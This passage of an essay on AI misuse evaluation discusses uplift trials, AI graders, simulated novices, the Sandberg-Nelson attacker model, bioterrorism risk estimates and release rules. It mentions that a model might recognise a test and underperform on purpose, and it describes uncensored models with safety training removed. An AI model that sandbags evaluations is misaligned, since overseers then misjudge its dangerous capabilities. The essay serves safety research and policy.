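Experts or AI graders can score how directly usable a model's answers are, which is much cheaper than a trial. Britain's AI Security Institute did this for fraud in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each test was a conversation of 12 fixed prompts, two for each stage of the crime from planning to scaling up. Some versions stated the criminal purpose and others disguised it.

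An AI grader scored each of the 20,088 answers from 1 to 6. A 1 was a refusal, a 2 was general information, a 3 was a draft that needed more work, and a 4 was material ready to use. Scores of 5 and 6 were for tools that could carry out tasks themselves. Of the answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more.

Safeguards made a large difference. Two uncensored models, whose safety training third parties had removed, gave answers at level 4 or above 22.5% of the time. One of them, a small version of Llama 3.1, had the highest predicted score for actionability even though larger models had more raw skill. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* says that the high-scoring answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. That seems too strong, because if every model setting received the same prompts,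 the paper's percentages imply that the two uncensored models produced only about a quarter of the answers at level 4 or above.

Mai and colleagues wrote prompts to represent non-technical criminals, technical criminals and organised groups, but the type of criminal hardly affected the scores. A criminal's skill may still matter, because all the prompts were written in advance and the study didn't test how well people ask questions, follow up on answers or use the results. The researchers also didn't compare the models with people searching the web, and relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the low scores may not hold for current ones.

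AI graders have their own biases. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to score 50 answers about chemical and biological dangers that an AI grader had already scored. The grader ranked the answers similarly to the experts (a rank correlation of 0.63), but its average score was 60 out of 100, compared with the experts' 42. If a developer had set its threshold at 50, the grader's average would have been above it and the experts' average below it. Grades like these can help compare two versions of a model, but experts need to calibrate the scale if a developer uses a fixed threshold.

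Even experts' grades don't measure what a novice can do with an answer. Researchers could test whether higher grades predict novices' success by giving novices differently graded answers for the same harmless task. If people with a level 4 answer succeed no more often than people with a level 3 answer, the scale is missing something that novices need.

### Simulate novices with a language model

A language model can play a novice at almost no cost and without fatigue, but it usually performs better than a real novice would. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared simulated pupils with 2,359 real ones who took reading tests in Norway. The real pupils answered about 69% of the questions correctly. Models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader scored between 96% and 99%, and the more capable models tended to be the least realistic. Random guessing produced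 a spread of scores closer to the real pupils' than any of these models did.

Simulated users behave unrealistically in conversation too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

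Overestimating novices' success can hide a growing danger, though it may seem like a cautious mistake. If a simulated novice already does well with an awkward interface, a simpler one can't raise its success rate much. The evaluation would then show little difference between the two interfaces, even if the simpler one would help real novices a lot.

Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by limiting how much of the text the model retained before answering. This is promising for reading tests, where they could compare the results with tens of thousands of real answers. Nobody has similar data for novices attempting dangerous tasks. Until someone does, simulated novices are most useful for finding faults in the instructions and software before a trial, and evaluators should not use them to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

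### Measure the time and money each success takes

Any trial can record the time and money participants spend at little extra expense. Suppose 20 novices each spend $50 and 30 hours with a chatbot, and four succeed. That is $250 and 150 hours per success. Another 20 novices each spend $400 and 10 hours with an agent, and ten succeed, which is $800 and 20 hours per success. The agent is more accessible to someone with money but little time, and less accessible to someone with only $100. This difference would be lost in a combined score, so evaluators should report time and money separately.

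### Fit trials around model releases

Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR's Luca Righetti, who worked on it. Four leading models came out while it was running. Righetti draws five lessons:

1. Trials don't fit into the days or weeks between the end of training and a release. They should run separately, perhaps twice a year, to check the faster tests that developers use in between.
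2. The main shortage is people who can run trials well, not money. One well-known biology question set cost an estimated $2.9 million, more than the whole trial.
3. Some dangers need much harder trials, such as whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons. Researchers should start piloting those now.
4. A trial is only one source of evidence. It may underestimate a model if participants are slow to learn how to use it, so organisers should explain their methods and collect predictions beforehand.
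5. Companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because safeguards also take months to develop.

A trial twice a year is a sensible compromise for models that a company can restrict later. Righetti accepts that it doesn't work for irreversible releases, or when the danger in the meantime would be too great. Righetti's optimism about cost is less convincing for a trial big enough to detect a doubling. At the same cost per person, 640 participants would cost about $8 million, though the real figure should be lower because many costs are fixed. Righetti adds that including another model is easy once the participants are there, but only if everyone in the AI group can use all the models. Comparing the models with each other would take a separate group for each.

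Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the time between trials with forecasts. They would use past trials to fit an equation of the form

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where each B is a model's score on a benchmark and each β shows how much uplift changes with that score. Developers would put a new model's scores into the equation and run a trial if the forecast passed a set limit, with occasional trials as spot checks.

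Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores is a sound idea, but there is very little data to base it on. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists only nine uplift ratios, from five studies with different tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one of Anthropic's trials and 1.5 in another, though both involved plans for acquiring biological weapons. With that much variation for a single model, an equation that uses several benchmarks could fit all nine results closely and still predict a tenth badly. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, the models' exam scores didn't predict how well users did. For now, forecasts could help evaluators decide which model to test next, but a low forecast is not good evidence that a model is safe.

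### Protect participants and publish carefully

Participants in Amazon's trial received a page about an imaginary attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, then spent hours planning that person's attack. This may make the plans more realistic, but it could distress volunteers, and it gives hundreds of people practice at planning mass-casualty attacks. Organisers should screen volunteers, tell them what the work involves before they agree, and let them stop without losing their pay. They could also give each person only one stage of the plan, so that nobody leaves with a complete plan, but the trial would then not measure how well people join the stages together.

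Publishing the results creates another risk, because an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use, through which interface and with which questions. Mai and colleagues therefore share their prompts, full grading scales and code only with researchers whose identity they have verified. Amazon didn't name its model, and the published paper describes the retest as well as the original problem.

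Secrecy can also distort the public record. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners were unlikely ever to be published because of commercial or security concerns. If companies are most reluctant to publish the most alarming results, the public record will make AI look less helpful to attackers than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes keep a confidential register where researchers record their plans before collecting data. The institute would then know about every registered trial, even if its results were never published, and could check whether the organisers had followed their own decision rule.

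Organisers can safely publish most of what readers need to judge a trial, while withholding the prompts, transcripts and plans. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a one-sentence summary that gives the participants, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect with its uncertainty interval, the comparison and the length of the study. An accessibility evaluation should add the interface and the users' budget. It should also state which effects the trial was too small to detect, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends.

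## When is a test of raw skill enough?

A test of raw skill is enough when skilled testers have tried hard to get the best performance from a model and it still scores too low to be much help to anyone. If the model scores well, the test isn't enough, because it doesn't measure whether novices can use what the model can do.

Even so, developers have good reasons to rely on tests of raw skill. If experts with the best available tools can't get a model to complete a task, novices probably can't either, so the test is more likely to overstate the risk from novices than to understate it. Developers can finish it before a release and repeat it for every new model. The result also doesn't depend on one interface. A trial might find that novices struggle with a model in a chat window, but within weeks another company could offer the same model in an app that does most of the task for them.

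Raw-skill tests also cost less, though the saving is smaller than it looks. Running another model through an existing question set costs little, but much of a set's value was in confirming that models did worse than experts, and METR points out that most sets lose that use within months. METR estimates that creating the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench cost about $3.3 million, not much less than the $3.8 million that two trials like Active Site's would cost.

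### Does the upper limit hold?

R(m) is the best score that any user could get from a model through any interface. Testers observe only the best score they got themselves, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats test results as lower bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with a better setup.

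GPT-4 Turbo, for example, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A developer who had taken 5% as the upper limit would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of at least 14.

For misuse, testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because testers can use a version without safety training or train the model specifically for the dangerous task. They expect testers to outperform amateurs but perhaps not states. A test of raw skill is therefore most believable as an upper limit on what novices could do, and novices are the people an accessibility test is about. Barnett and Thiergart still think it extremely likely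 that current evaluations miss important threats or get too little out of the models. A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Training it on correct examples could prevent this, but only for tasks where people have such examples.

The upper limit also assumes that users add nothing of their own, but novices with AI sometimes beat the model alone, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. A developer can deal with both problems by adding a margin to the model's score. Suppose the developer wants to rule out an uplift of 10 percentage points, novices score 5% with other tools, and the model alone scores 6%. If a better scaffold might add 3 points and users another 4, novices could reach 13%, an uplift of 8 points, so the model passes. If the model alone scored 9%, the same margin would give an uplift of 11 points, and the developer would need a trial with people.

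The size of the margin is partly a guess. Testers could base the allowance for scaffolds on how much the score rose in their last round of improvements, but GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% shows how wrong that could be. The best current models outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so for them even a correct upper limit is too high to rule anything out.

### Should tests start with experts?

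One objection to novice trials is that they test the wrong people. An experienced biologist may lack only one piece of knowledge, knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so experts should be able to use a model's dangerous skills before novices can. If developers waited for novices to succeed before adding safeguards, experts could already have had help from several generations of models. Past attackers, including Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, often had training. A senior researcher at a US Army biodefence institute was probably responsible for the anthrax attacks of 2001.

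A mathematical model in *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) gives this argument some support. In the model, an attacker has to get through a series of steps, from intention to release. The chance of passing each step depends on the attacker's power (skill and resources) and follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak attackers, then rises steeply and levels off near 1. Power is distributed among attackers according to a power law, so weak attackers are very common and strong ones very rare. If an attack happens in this model, it probably came from a powerful attacker, even though there are many more weak ones. But when there are fewer steps, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source.

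A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose weak attackers make a million attempts, with a 0.2 chance of passing each step, while strong attackers make a thousand, with a 0.8 chance.

| Steps | Successes by weak attackers | Successes by strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | 168 |
| 5 | 320 | 328 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 512 |

Weak attackers outnumber strong ones by a thousand to one, but strong attackers are four times as likely to complete each step, so about equal numbers of each remain after five steps (4⁵ = 1,024). If an AI agent completed three of the eight steps for everyone, weak attackers would go from almost no successes to about as many as strong attackers. Under this model, it therefore makes sense to test experts while an attack has many difficult steps, and to test novices as AI takes over those steps.

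Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most. Suppose weak attackers have only a 1 in 10,000 chance at one of the five steps, and AI ensures that everyone succeeds at the other four. Weak attackers would then succeed 100 times and strong ones 800 times.

*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that there is such a step for new biological agents. Nobody can calculate from an agent's design how it will spread in the real world, and testing this is slow and expensive. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier ones, and concludes that only well-resourced attackers could manage it. These figures come from theoretical reasoning, not measurement. The argument is also weaker for known agents, which are the subject of OpenAI's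 threshold for novices. However, Montague expects known diseases to be easier to contain because of existing vaccines and knowledge.

### Two groups, two questions

Tests of experts are better at showing whether a model adds to what the most capable attackers can do, while tests of novices show how many more people could become capable. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates both effects for individuals or very small groups who might try to cause an epidemic with an engineered virus.

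Righetti compares the present risk with the risk after AI has passed a threshold based on what people achieve with its help. To pass it, AI would have to raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points in a randomised trial. It would also have to help produce attack plans that experts consider satisfactory. The table's last column is the product of Righetti's rounded estimates. It gives attempts by people able to make the virus, including those whom the authorities would stop.

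| Group | People | Able to make the virus | Attempts a year per million able people | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.3, unchanged | 0.009, rising to 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.006, rising to 0.132 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 | 0.002, rising to 0.040 |

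The PhDs now account for about half of these attempts. Once AI passed the threshold, their share would fall to less than a tenth, even though twice as many of them could make the virus as now. Part of this drop comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would double the attempt rate among less trained people. Without it, the PhDs' share would still fall to about 17%.

All these inputs are judgements. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed them and reached similar medians, but their estimates ranged very widely. The ability of graduates is especially uncertain. Righetti's present figure for them is 1%. Later, 6.6% of Active Site's internet group, who were mostly undergraduates, completed the core tasks, but those tasks were simpler and could be done separately. If graduates are already more capable than Righetti assumed, they matter more even without AI.

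Expert tests are also a less reliable early warning for novices than the objection suggests. Experts will probably reach any given level of performance first, but they won't necessarily gain the most. If an agent learns to do a whole task, a specialist who already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points, while someone who has never succeeded could gain far more. An expert trial might then show little uplift from a model that had just made the task possible for beginners.

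Companies have included experts in trials of written plans and on-screen tasks, but nobody appears to have published a wet laboratory trial of how much AI helps them. METR explains that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define in new research, and that dangerous research needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ greatly, so two randomly chosen groups might not be comparable unless they were large.

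One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with only the internet and a similar task with both the internet and AI. Half start with AI and half without it. Each person's results are compared with their own, so a professor's long experience doesn't distort the result. The two tasks have to be equally difficult, and people who start with AI may learn something that helps them later without it, which would make the uplift look smaller.

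Until someone runs an uplift trial, a raw-skill test is a better substitute for a trial with experts than for one with novices, because the testers, like experts, already ask good questions. But the test still can't show uplift, because the model may correctly answer a hard question that an expert could have answered without it.

### Open weights

A low accessibility score is least useful for an open-weight model. After release, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model, remove its refusals, put it in an agent and host the result for people who couldn't run it themselves. The trial measured S(u, m, i) for one model m and one interface i, and outsiders can now change both.

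Open weights also weaken the upper limit. Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers who have the weights are in essentially the same position as the testers, so the testers lose the advantage of special versions and extra training. Stolen weights have the same effect, so a developer who relies on that advantage also has to keep the weights secure.

Developers should therefore test an open-weight model after training it for the dangerous task. They need to decide how much computing power, data and expertise a plausible attacker would have, and state those limits, because the result depends heavily on them. They should also add a larger margin for scaffolds that don't exist yet, since they can't withdraw the model when one appears. If raw skill is high, they should assume accessibility will be high too.

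Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so a trial that finds large uplift from a closed model gives some warning that people may soon be able to download a model that provides similar uplift.

### When a low score becomes an excuse

The main danger of measuring accessibility is that a developer could use a low score to justify releasing a highly capable model with weak safeguards. The developer could easily get a low score without cheating, because a clumsy interface, volunteers who have rarely used a chatbot, and a short time limit would each lower it. Weak elicitation can also lower a raw-skill score, but there are more ways to underestimate what novices could do.

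Low scores can also become outdated quickly. Active Site's result can't justify releasing a new model, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had hindered participants. Jia and colleagues have a related worry that biosecurity workers will rely too much on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory.

Righetti estimates that AI beyond the threshold, without safeguards or other countermeasures, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0% and add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. At that rate, relying on an outdated low score for the six months between trials could add about 6,000 expected deaths. The true figure could be far lower or higher, and an attacker might need longer than six months to prepare, but the estimate is still a strong reason to keep safeguards in place until the next trial.

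### A rule for four cases

Developers could combine the two kinds of test in a simple rule. Before testing, they would decide what counts as high raw skill and what counts as high accessibility for a particular harm.

| Result | What it justifies | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Low raw skill | Release without a trial with people | Until more training, new tools or a better scaffold could raise the score past the margin |
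| High raw skill, low accessibility | Release through a service the developer controls, with safeguards | Six months at most, or until the model or interface changes significantly |
| High raw skill, high accessibility | Strong safeguards, with the dangerous capabilities open only to vetted users | Until tests show that ordinary users can't get the dangerous help |
| High raw skill, unknown accessibility | The same precautions as for high accessibility, and a trial | Until the trial produces a clear result |

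In the first case, the score has to be low enough to leave the margin described above. The developer should repeat the test when a much better scaffold appears, even if the model hasn't changed. A developer can't withdraw open weights if the repeat test gives a higher score, so it should treat a borderline score as high before releasing them.

The second case applies only if accessibility is low for everyone the threshold is meant to cover. A model that helps trained biologists a lot doesn't qualify, even if it doesn't help novices at all. The trial can justify a wider release than the developer would otherwise allow, or fewer restrictions on harmless questions, but it can't justify removing the safeguards or publishing the weights. The six-month limit matches the twice-yearly trials that METR proposes. The period should end early if a new agent or a much simpler app comes out, because either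 could remove the obstacle that stopped the novices.

A model that scores high on both raw skill and accessibility should keep its restrictions however long it has been on the market without a known incident, because serious attacks are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence of safety. Before relaxing the restrictions, the developer would need to run a trial with the safeguards switched on and have skilled testers try to get around them. The developer also shouldn't publish the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

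The accessibility of today's most capable models is usually unknown, and OpenAI and Anthropic were right to add safeguards before they had proof that novices could benefit. But a developer that never runs a trial to find out saves money while legitimate researchers continue to lose access. A regulator could require developers to begin the trial within six months of release. The restrictions would stay if the developer missed the deadline or if the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect.
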